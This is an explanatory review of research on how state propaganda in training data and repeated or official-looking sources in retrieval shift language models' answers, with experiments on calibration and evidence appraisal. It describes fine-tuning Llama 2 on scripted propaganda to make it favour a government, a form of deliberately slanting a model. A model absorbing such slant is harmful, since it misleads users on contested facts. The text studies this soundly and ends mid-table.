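The researchers began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They then looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus of web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state text that human readers usually concluded there had been copying.

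More than 3.1 million of the roughly 189 million pages in the Chinese corpus matched, or 1.64%. The share was higher among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for one search term. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. Most of the text had spread elsewhere on the web, much as claims from the glyphosate review spread through documents that cite it.

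The researchers point out that this is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it counts state text wherever it was copied but Wikipedia text only on its own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the state text was still ahead by a factor of 12. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, so 3.1 million is not a count of reprints.

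Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models train on, so the next study tested whether models could reproduce state media text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each phrase and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. This is good evidence that the models had trained on state text or copies of it, but a model can complete a phrase and still give answers that contradict it.

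The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed the training text themselves. They took Llama 2 13B, a model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies of it extra training on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
- ordinary Chinese web pages with the state text removed

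All the copies then received the same training in following English instructions. Another model, GPT-4o, compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received only this training, and judged which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons when asked in Chinese. All three sets of documents made its answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The controls show that the result wasn't just due to training on Chinese or on news about the same events. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those that share characters with Chinese.

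The 80% figure is the share of answers that moved in the government's favour, and doesn't measure how far they moved. In one example, the change was large. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After further training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that it is not, and called China a democratic country. Neither answer was hedged with a word like "probably", so in this case at least, the extra training reversed the model's answer without changing how certain it sounded.

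A referee for *Nature* raised the serious objection that the extra training text was almost all propaganda, whereas a commercial model is trained on propaganda mixed with neutral and opposing text. The scripted articles also came late in training, when text tends to influence a model more than earlier text does. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, and say it shows a plausible mechanism. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but that doesn't answer the objection about the mix of text.

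### Do commercial models show the same slant?

The team looked for the effect in commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and in English. If Chinese state text had shifted a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese. The team translated GPT-3.5's answers into a single language, and nine research assistants compared them in pairs without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

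Larger models showed a bigger gap. With GPT-4o as the judge, the answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o itself. The gap also appeared with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The final study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and politics, in both the local language and English. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with a free press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English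 with Spanish or, for three of the four models, with Chinese.

These comparisons can't show that state media caused the difference. People who write in Chinese may think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English, for reasons other than scripted news, and even ordinary Chinese web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to the government. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in many ways. The researchers acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best fits all six. That seems fair, though most of the support comes from the experiment with Llama 2.

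The models in the paper were old by the time it came out, so the team repeated several of the studies on newer ones. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, all nine newer models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the relationship with press freedom also persists. In both audits the team left out questions that a model refused to answer, which it had not done in the paper. In the first audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Gemini refused 23.8%.

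*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models also complete more of the state phrases from memory. Part of this rise may come from changes to the test. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them longer answers, and counted a match anywhere in the answer. These changes don't explain why the models still complete state phrases more often than other web text, because the team tested both the same way.

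DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time. Its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, which left little room for a gap. Because a comparison between languages can miss a slant present in both, the 59% figure is not good evidence that the model was less slanted than the others.

### From states to companies

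Waight and colleagues write that their argument about powerful actors applies to any large institution, including companies, though their data don't cover any companies. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a critical mass of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and spoken mainly in one country.

A company can meet the first two conditions for a narrow topic. If a product has few independent studies, the manufacturer's descriptions and shops' copies of them could easily make up most of the text about it. The third condition rarely applies. Sellers reassure customers in every language they sell in, so a model might give the same slanted answer in all of them, as DeepSeek did about China. The influence would be no weaker, but researchers would need another way to detect it.

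Another difference is that the Chinese government can remove criticism as well as publish praise, while Monsanto could not delete IARC's verdict on glyphosate or the news about its own emails. A model trained on the web has therefore seen a lot of text on both sides of the glyphosate debate. The Llama 2 experiment added text from one side at a time, so it provides little evidence about a case like that.

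Mica may be closer to the Chinese case than glyphosate is. Critical findings on eating mica are missing from the corpus because the research hasn't been done, rather than because anyone censored it. A company that withholds unfavourable trials creates a similar gap. In both situations there is little opposing text, so a moderate amount of reassurance could dominate. This is only an argument by analogy, and even for mica the corpus may contain EFSA's opinion, which is free to read and clearly worded.

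The largest difference is in what the researchers measured. Their judges decided which of two answers reflected better on a government, but the more favourable answer can also be the more hedged one. Whether a country is well governed is also partly a matter of opinion. The worry about commercial text is that a model will be too sure of its answer to a factual question, such as whether a food additive damages kidneys, and none of the six studies measured how sure the models were.

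The team did run one audit on a factual health question, reported in the paper's supplement. It collected childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should receive a given dose. The models gave the American age most often, in 64.8% to 77.8% of cases depending on the model. Many countries use the same ages as the United States, but where the official age differed, the models still gave the American one at least half the time.

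GPT-4o did a little better on countries whose language is spoken almost nowhere else. For doses where the national schedule differed from the American one, it gave the national age an estimated 16.8% of the time if 98% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and 8% if only 60% did. This fits the idea that an institution has more influence when it dominates the text in a language, but the prevalence of the American schedule suggests that a larger body of text elsewhere can outweigh that influence.

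The audit still differs considerably from a test of commercial safety claims. Health ministries wrote the schedules, and they weren't selling anything. The questions didn't name a country, so a model had to infer it from the language, and the American age was less a false answer than an answer for the wrong country. The researchers also told the models to reply with a single number, which left no room to note that schedules vary or to express uncertainty.

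None of the studies described here trained a model on company text and then measured its confidence in a safety claim. Methods for doing this exist, and the main requirement is to vary the number of studies separately from the number of pages. Researchers could invent a food additive, so that it appeared in no model's earlier training data, and train copies of one model on different sets of documents. One set might describe seven studies on seven pages, another the same seven studies on 140 pages, and a third a single study on 140 pages. A fourth could contain 140 pages about the additive's colour and price, to test whether familiarity alone affects confidence.

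The researchers would then test recall, assertion and stated confidence separately, and finally give every copy the same new study that found harm. If the copy given one study repeated across 140 pages were as confident that the additive is safe as the copy given seven studies, and as slow to change its answer, its confidence would reflect the number of pages rather than the evidence.

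## Do models notice who funded a claim and how often one source is repeated?

A model that receives documents through retrieval can read who wrote each one and can sometimes work out which of them copy each other, whereas a model that answers from training can't go back to the documents it learned from. A model using retrieval could therefore avoid the error in the earlier example, where 140 web pages about seven studies were counted as 140 studies. Three experiments from 2026 tested how far models use this kind of information. All three used invented cases, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

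### One extra copy against a government agency

For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and events. The two tables in a pair differ in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the two versions are equally plausible. A model reads both tables and answers a question about that detail with "A" or "B". The researchers tested 13 downloadable models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Many models favour a table because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

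The researchers first recorded the probability that each model gave to "A" when neither table had a source. Then they attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media accounts, and recorded the probability again. If the probability of "A" rises from 50% to 70% when table A is attributed to an agency and table B to a social media account, the model's preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Recording the shift in the model's internal probability comes closer to measuring confidence than counting its answers would. But the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

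Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none, and 11 of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers. Models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulations and accounts with more followers, but academic titles made little difference. The agencies were fictional and the prompt gave no evidence that they were credible, so an official-sounding name was enough for models to favour them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a claimed source changed how much weight a message received, even when nothing in the conversation authenticated the source. By inference, a company might get the same benefit by publishing through an institute with a neutral name.

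The models stopped preferring institutional sources when a rival claim was repeated. Schuster and colleagues compared one table from a government agency with a rival claim from social media, and varied how the rival claim appeared.

| The social media side | Average shift in probability, in points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 |
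| One table, with two accounts named above it | 6.2 |

A second copy from the same account shifted the probability by 30 points, even though it contained no new information and should have had no effect. All 13 models ended up favouring the social media claim. Naming a second account that agreed above a single table moved the models by only 6 points, though a second account might add some evidence. The models responded mainly to the text appearing twice and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, a government label on a table moved the probability about 30 points in its favour over a table with no source. Repeating the unsourced table once moved the probability 46 points the other way.

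Adding an instruction that repetition should not influence the answer weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. (Retraining one small model worked better.)

The team also tried a version with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the right answer when two unsourced tables contradict each other. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only one gave it a probability above 50%. This is a bad sign for questions such as the safety of mica, where the right answer is "nobody knows".

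Other experiments give conflicting results on how strong the repetition effect is. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, most models discounted exact repetitions heavily. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested were older and had no chance to reason, which may explain part of the conflict. But web pages seldom repeat each other word for word, and what shops and blogs do with a press release is closer to paraphrasing. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct support.

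How much a near-copy should count depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the other reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated this for a source that issues three agreeing reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. Together they are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are exact copies. A rule that counts every source once therefore discards some evidence unless the reports are exact copies.

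The researchers then gave four recent models sets of such reports and told them exactly how the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probabilities. Telling them to count each source once made both less accurate when the reports were independent. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had trouble with copies. The same instruction reduced its mean squared error on copies by 0.030, so without it, the model's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) must have been at least 17 percentage points. The best current models can evidently do the arithmetic when told how the reports depend on each other. With real pages, a model would have to work that out first, because a shop's product page doesn't show how far it depends on the manufacturer's leaflet.

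### Recognising the better source without following it

To use information about a source, a model must recognise which source is better and then give it more weight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested these steps separately. They gave 13 AI systems 500 short everyday scenarios they had written, such as one about which cabinet holds a reference binder. In that example, a trusted record shows where the binder was at 10:00, and two observers later disagree about where it is. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases, and the other in four.

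The *reliability swap* exchanges these two track records and leaves everything else the same. If the competing answers are A and B, the effect of the swap is

Pr(chooses B, when B's observer has the better record) − Pr(chooses B, when A's observer has it),

in percentage points. A model that always sides with the observer who has the better record scores 100, and a model that ignores the records scores zero. The researchers also asked each model, in a separate conversation, which observer had the better record.

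Most of the larger models answered that question almost perfectly, but their swap effects ranged from 0 to 100 points. Qwen3.8-27B named the better observer 99.5% of the time and had a swap effect of zero. GPT-6 Sol named the better observer every time and had a swap effect of 100 points. The effect was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 for Grok 4.3 and 88 for Kimi K2.6. Two earlier versions of the Qwen model had effects of 0.7 and 4 points, so newer models did not always have larger effects.

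This gap is possible because a model can name the better observer just by comparing seven with four, but to say where the binder is, it has to bring in the track records without being asked and weigh them against everything else in the text. Other features of the text can determine its answer instead. Qwen3.5-27B had a swap effect of 0.7 points, but changing the order of the evidence moved its choices by 44 points. Its swap effect was the same in scenarios where it had correctly named the better observer both times, so failure to recognise the better source can't explain the small effect. Restating the facts just before the question raised the effect to about 26 points, which suggests that the model had the information but made little use of it.

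A low score is not necessarily a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues marked no choice as correct. The observers' evidence only partly identified the object, so a cautious model could set both reports aside and keep the 10:00 record, which would also give a swap effect of zero. Still, on a question with two possible answers, an observer who is right half the time does no better than chance, so it makes sense to side with the other observer. A score of 100 also doesn't measure how confident a model is.

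### Two speakers with one source

To measure the *independence contrast*, the team gives a model two agreeing reports that trace back either to one original record, such as a single photograph, or to two separate records. The contrast is how much more often, in percentage points, the model chooses the reported answer when the records are separate.

In a further test, the researchers built up the evidence in steps. First, one messenger passed on a record, then repeated it. Next, a second messenger passed on the same record in place of the repetition. Finally, the second messenger passed on a separate record instead. The table shows results for three commercial models in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Figures below the first row are changes in percentage points.

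| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the better observer | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Reliability swap | 100 | 6.3 | 33 |
| Independence contrast | 0.7 | 70.2 | 55 |
| Same messenger repeats the record | −23 | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Second messenger, same record | −1.3 | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| Second messenger, separate record | 42.3 | 75 | 27 |

GPT-5.4 was the best at discounting repeated information. Adding a second messenger who had nothing new to report shifted its choices by only 4 points in total (2.7 plus 1.3), while adding a separate record shifted them by 75 points. But GPT-5.4 made almost no use of the observers' track records, which GPT-6 Sol followed every time.

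For Claude Opus 4.7, adding a second messenger who passed on the same record raised the share of choices by 27 points in total. Giving that messenger a separate record raised it by another 27 points, so in this test the repetition had as much effect as the new record. A web search that returned a study and a blog post about it might have a similar effect.

GPT-6 Sol was 23 points *less* likely to choose a claim after the messenger repeated it. That is also a mistake, since a copy isn't evidence for or against a claim. The model's independence contrast was 0.7, but this probably doesn't mean it ignores whether reports are independent. In those scenarios, both observers had either a good record or a chance-level one, and that difference alone moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, leaving almost no room for anything else to affect them. In the stepwise test, a separate record moved its choices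 by 42 points.

When the same messenger repeated a record, the three models became at most 17 points more likely to choose the claim, whereas Schuster and colleagues found an average shift of 30 points in probability. This may be partly because the scenarios state which original record each message passes on. Readers of web pages usually lack that information, so the commercial models may do worse on real search results than in this test. The researchers also found that once a trusted record settled the question, the stronger models chose the right answer at least 96% of the time, and the differences between them largely disappeared. Sources and copies therefore matter most when nothing settles the question, as with mica.

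### Impossible statistics in professional language

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check the numbers in a report or respond to its professional appearance. They invented workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked an AI assistant for its best estimate. The disputed numbers were the share of customers a start-up keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, and the prevalence of a disease in a county. They ran more than a million trials on models that included six with reasoning switched on: three versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1.

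One source, an analyst in the start-up case, gives an estimate that the other three contradict. Suppose the analyst says 75% and the others average 46%. The researchers score a model's estimate as

(estimate − 46) / (75 − 46),

so a model that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1, one that goes with the others scores 0, and an estimate of 60.5% scores 0.5.

The simplest version of the analyst's message gave only the estimate. A fuller one described a sensible method, and another added valid statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% based on 2,400 customer accounts. A further version kept the method but gave an impossible interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, sampling error alone gives an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. In the advertising case, the impossible figure was a P value of 0.00003. The experiment compared 14 regions, which can form two groups of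 seven in only 3,432 ways, so its P value could not fall below about 0.0003.

When the analyst stood alone, a description of a sensible method moved the models most of the way towards the analyst's figure. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that additional shift. Impossible statistics should add nothing, and arguably they should count against the analyst. But most models gave hardly any more weight to an analyst who described an inappropriate method in heavy jargon than to one who gave only the estimate.

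When asked to review the start-up claim by itself, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. But in the group chats, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of cases, and in about half of those it still endorsed the analyst. In one example, it called the interval "suspicious" and then gave the analyst "significant weight".

This contrast has limits. The review prompt told the models to look for statistical problems, and under it they criticised every valid claim too. The advertising flaw was too hard for most of them to spot, with none doing so in more than 23% of reviews, so they couldn't be expected to take it into account. Some models did react in the start-up case, where the flaw was easiest to see. When asked which source was most credible, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 98% of the time when the statistics were valid and 52% of the time when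 they were impossible.

Pradhan and Goley then added three kinds of warning. Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. Telling them to verify that the statistics were consistent lowered the analyst's influence in all six models, but it did so for valid statistics as well as impossible ones. The most specific warning was a checklist of the types of flaw in the experiment, which no ordinary user would know in advance. The table shows the analyst's influence before and after the checklist, on the scale from 0 to 1.

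| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.64 → 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.36 |

With the checklist, the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. The two larger Claude models also gave valid statistics much less weight than before, but GPT-5.4 became considerably better at telling the two kinds apart while giving valid ones only a little less weight. These results are more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion that even the checklist produced only "blanket skepticism".

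To look for a cause, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3 and OLMo. When a model saw only the analyst's claim, a classifier trained on one subject could usually tell valid numbers from impossible ones in another. In the group chat, that classifier fell to about chance, while one that separated sensible from inappropriate methods kept working. Pradhan and Goley suggest that this difference comes from training text, in which analytical language often accompanies good sources but published statistics are hardly ever impossible. A model would therefore have little chance to learn to catch bad numbers. They did not test this explanation directly.

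### Hints of a conflict of interest

The same experiment also varied whether sources had a stake in the outcome. In some chats, a message ended with a short hint of a conflict of interest. The analyst might add "Same model I built when I sourced them", implying that they had brought the start-up to the firm. An advertising agency that reported good results might use those results to ask for twice its fee.

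These hints made almost no difference. According to the paper's appendix, the analyst's influence rose by 0.018 on average when the chat disclosed a conflict. The change ranged from −0.006 in GPT-5.4 to +0.027 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the analyst stood alone, influence rose by 0.056. Adding a sensible method and valid statistics to the bare estimate raised the analyst's influence by 0.445, about 25 times the average effect of disclosure.

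The experiment didn't contain any funding statements, so it can't show that models ignore them. A reader needs some knowledge of business to see why "They came in on the B" is a conflict (it means that a customer had invested in the start-up). In the disease case, some of the supposed conflicts read more like credentials. One epidemiologist's model had featured at a professional conference, and another had predicted an outbreak two weeks before the state did. Language models could reasonably give those epidemiologists more weight.

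The appendix also gives one figure per model without separating the analyst's conflicts from those of the other sources. A sensible reader should move away from the analyst's view if the analyst has a stake in the outcome, but towards it if the bank disagreeing with the analyst does. These two reasonable effects could cancel out in an average over all the disclosures. The result still shows that a weak hint of self-interest has very little influence compared with a well-described method.

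### Sponsored reports in scientific form

Company-funded drug trials typically report their method, sample size and confidence intervals, the features that influenced models most in the group chats. Much of that influence is deserved, since Lundh's review found sponsored trials no worse than others on the usual quality checks, and funding seems to inflate the measured benefit only modestly. A model that barely adjusts for a disclosed financial interest may therefore be nearly right about a single trial.

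A model could still be badly wrong about a set of trials if the sponsor had withheld others. The experiments measured which answer a model gave or favoured, and the scenarios had no unpublished evidence to look for, so they can't show whether a model would check a trial register after seeing a sponsor's name. Invented chats about start-ups are also weak evidence of how models judge real medical studies.

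The results on copies apply more directly. If a search returns a sponsored study and several pages that restate it, some models will probably count the study more than once, especially if the pages don't name it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. When the origin of each message was spelled out, an echo had an effect of 4 points on GPT-5.4 and 27 on Claude Opus 4.7. Both models already have successors, which may respond differently.

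Skewed training and skewed retrieval could also reinforce each other. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models adopted a source's error more often when it matched an answer they already found plausible. A model trained on reassuring text about a product might therefore accept a reassuring page more readily than a critical one. Nobody has tested this with safety claims.

Every source in these experiments also gave an answer, such as a nationality, a cabinet or a percentage, whereas EFSA's panel gave none for mica. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested chose a government agency's claim over one from a single social media account, but the agency was stating a fact. When an agency says the data are missing and a shop calls its glitter edible, only the shop gives the model an answer to choose.

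## Do models recognise weak or missing scientific evidence?

EFSA's panel read the few studies it had, judged the ones on E 554 too limited to use, and declined to say whether mica is safe. A language model that could do the same would be much harder to mislead with reassuring text. Researchers have tested parts of this ability, mostly in medicine and biology, by comparing models' conclusions with those of experts or with experimental results.

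### The same studies as the experts

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test built from 100 Cochrane reviews. Annotators turned the reviews' conclusions into 284 questions, such as whether a heart implant prevents more strokes than drugs do. Each of 24 models read the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind a conclusion and chose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

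DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, answering 62% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60% correctly. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong. Many Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of their evidence from very low to high, and the models' accuracy rose steadily with that rating. Every model did badly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and the better models often chose "no difference" instead.

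One such question was whether daily testing of people who had been in contact with a Covid case at school led to more infections than ten days of isolation. The only study was a trial with many missing test results and a wide confidence interval, so the reviewers called the effect uncertain. No model answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with a quarter fewer infections or a fifth more. It also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

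The answer key also contains some cases of this error, which Altman and Bland warned about, because the annotators recorded "no difference" whenever a review reported "no significant difference". On another question that every model missed, two studies of surgical drains gave conflicting results, and DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect". It was marked wrong because the reviewers had pooled the studies and found no significant difference. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore have been reasonably cautious.

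Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. But a study counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 itself gave the review's answer when shown that study alone. For questions with only one study, this check was nearly the same as the test, so the gap in accuracy partly measures how consistent the model's answers were.

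The Covid question is better evidence that the models lack scepticism, and so is the failure of a more careful prompt. When the researchers told the models to note each study's design and population and to grade its evidence, accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%.

### Newer models and conflicting studies

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones read individual papers well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts on structured tasks of this kind, but still needed to improve at criticising methods and spotting contradictions.

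*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark on contradictory evidence. The researchers gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. The models first had to say how the abstracts related to the question. The table shows their average accuracy on this task.

| What the abstracts contain | Correctly identified | Most common way of understating the conflict |
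|---|---|---|
| Findings that fit together | 80.5% | – |
| A conflict that differences between the studies explain | 47.8% | 29.7% called the findings compatible |
| A conflict that the abstracts leave unexplained | 50.6% | 34.9% thought the studies' differences explained it |
| No answer to the question | 76.7% | – |

So the models often understated how serious a conflict was. GPT-6.1 Terra did best, with 79% correct across all the questions.

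For unexplained conflicts, reviewers chose the better-supported conclusion, for example by preferring a randomised trial to a preliminary experiment. The models reached the reviewers' conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time, even after the researchers told them that the conflict was real and that they should commit to one answer. According to an automated analysis, the model gave no main conclusion in 69% of the failures.

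This hedging is the opposite of what MedEvidence found, and some of it may be sensible. One question was about how the hormone ANP affects the enzyme renin. Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, others found that it inhibits renin, and the reviewers settled on inhibition. A model that only described the disagreement would fail the question, but its answer might still serve a user quite well. Several models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, ran with reasoning switched off, so the scores may understate their ability.

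The results were better when the abstracts contained no answer. One question was how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts covered only how prolactin affects sodium. The models handled such questions acceptably 78% of the time on average without help. When the researchers told them that the evidence was insufficient and how to respond, the average rose to 88%, and GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash passed at least 99% of the time. Ordinary users usually can't give that help, because they don't know that the evidence is missing.

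### Grading a claim without the studies

People usually ask a chatbot about a product without supplying any studies. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested something closer to this in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. He asked 22 downloadable models to grade the evidence for single-sentence medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six models gave no usable grades. The others had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly worse than guessing at random, and their grades barely correlated with the official ones.

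A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did better, with about 47% correct. Tayebi Arasteh infers that this activity contains information about the strength of evidence that the models' answers don't reflect. The accuracy figure only weakly supports this, because 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored slightly higher. The classifier ranked claims in roughly the right order, but it relied mostly on their wording and didn't generalise to other topics or grading systems.

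The official grades are also questionable. About 96% of them came from ranking trials by an automatic score for risk of bias. A model that saw only a one-sentence finding had no information about how the trial had hidden its treatments or lost patients to follow-up, and a human expert would have struggled too. The study is good evidence that these models' stated grades are worthless for such claims, but weaker evidence about well-known questions with a large literature, or about the largest current models, which it did not include.

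### Probabilities and the Brier score

Unlike these tests, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) asked a model how likely a claim was to be true. Each hypothesis predicted the result of a real experiment, for instance that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The researchers hid that result, showed the model up to 16 results from related experiments, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Their main test had 2,000 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology, and half of them were true.

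They scored the answers with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If a model gives hypothesis *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, and *o*ᵢ is 1 when the hypothesis is true and 0 when it is false, the score over *N* hypotheses is

(1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the hypothesis is true and 0.81 if it is false, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

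The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, where lower is better. An overconfident forecast of 90% and an underconfident forecast of 50% both score 0.25.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored no better than someone who answered 50% every time. Yet given one true and one false hypothesis from the same area, Claude Opus 5 assigned the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74% of the time.

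A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score. Suppose half the hypotheses are true, and a model gives every true one 30% and every false one 10%. It ranks them perfectly, but its score is (0.7² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.25, the same as if it gave every hypothesis 50%.

The real models also gave probabilities that were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. This term is slightly misleading because a model that gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true, when the right figure is 30%, gives too high a probability that it is false. The test's design may be partly responsible, since half of its hypotheses are true. A biologist who expects most drugs to have no effect on most genes would also start too low. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, their calibration improved modestly but their rankings got worse.

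The researchers also revealed the results one at a time to see how much each one changed a model's estimate. All the models overreacted, except possibly one that the team had trained to be calibrated. Qwen3 without reasoning overreacted the most. Its changes in log odds were about eight times too large, so a move from 50% to 90% after one experiment should have been a move to about 57%. The two commercial models overreacted less than Qwen3 did, but they also gave some results the wrong relative weight. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements that experts considered more relevant.

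### Why the studies point in different directions

The findings of Igoe and colleagues are compatible with each other, because a model that starts with too little confidence and then adjusts too much after each result can appear underconfident in one test and overconfident in another. Their findings are harder to reconcile with those of MedEvidence.

Part of the difference comes from how the tests were scored. Models lost marks in MedEvidence for committing to an answer when the right answer was that nobody knew, whereas on Zhang and colleagues' hardest questions they lost marks for refusing to commit. A model that always tended to give middling answers could therefore look overconfident in the first test and evasive in the second.

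The form of the evidence may also matter. The two medical tests used papers and abstracts, in which scientists state their conclusions in fluent professional prose. Igoe and colleagues instead gave the models short structured results. A well-described method strongly influenced models in Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats, so models might be less sceptical of a paper than of its numbers alone. Nobody has tested this by presenting the same studies in both forms.

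A model that is underconfident in the sense Igoe and colleagues measured could still be too reassuring, because the effect of a low probability depends on what the hypothesis claims. A low probability for "this drug works" looks like healthy scepticism, but if a model gives an equally low probability to "this additive damages the kidneys", the user will think the additive is probably fine. Igoe and colleagues did not test claims about product safety, and their result gives no reason to expect models to be cautious about it.

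### Declining to answer

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out that most tests of scientific reasoning assume every question has a definite answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions that included the option "I abstain from answering". They wrote 194 questions about findings in Arctic science, then made a second version of each in which they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. The table shows how often five of the models abstained.

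| Model | Correct answer available | Correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

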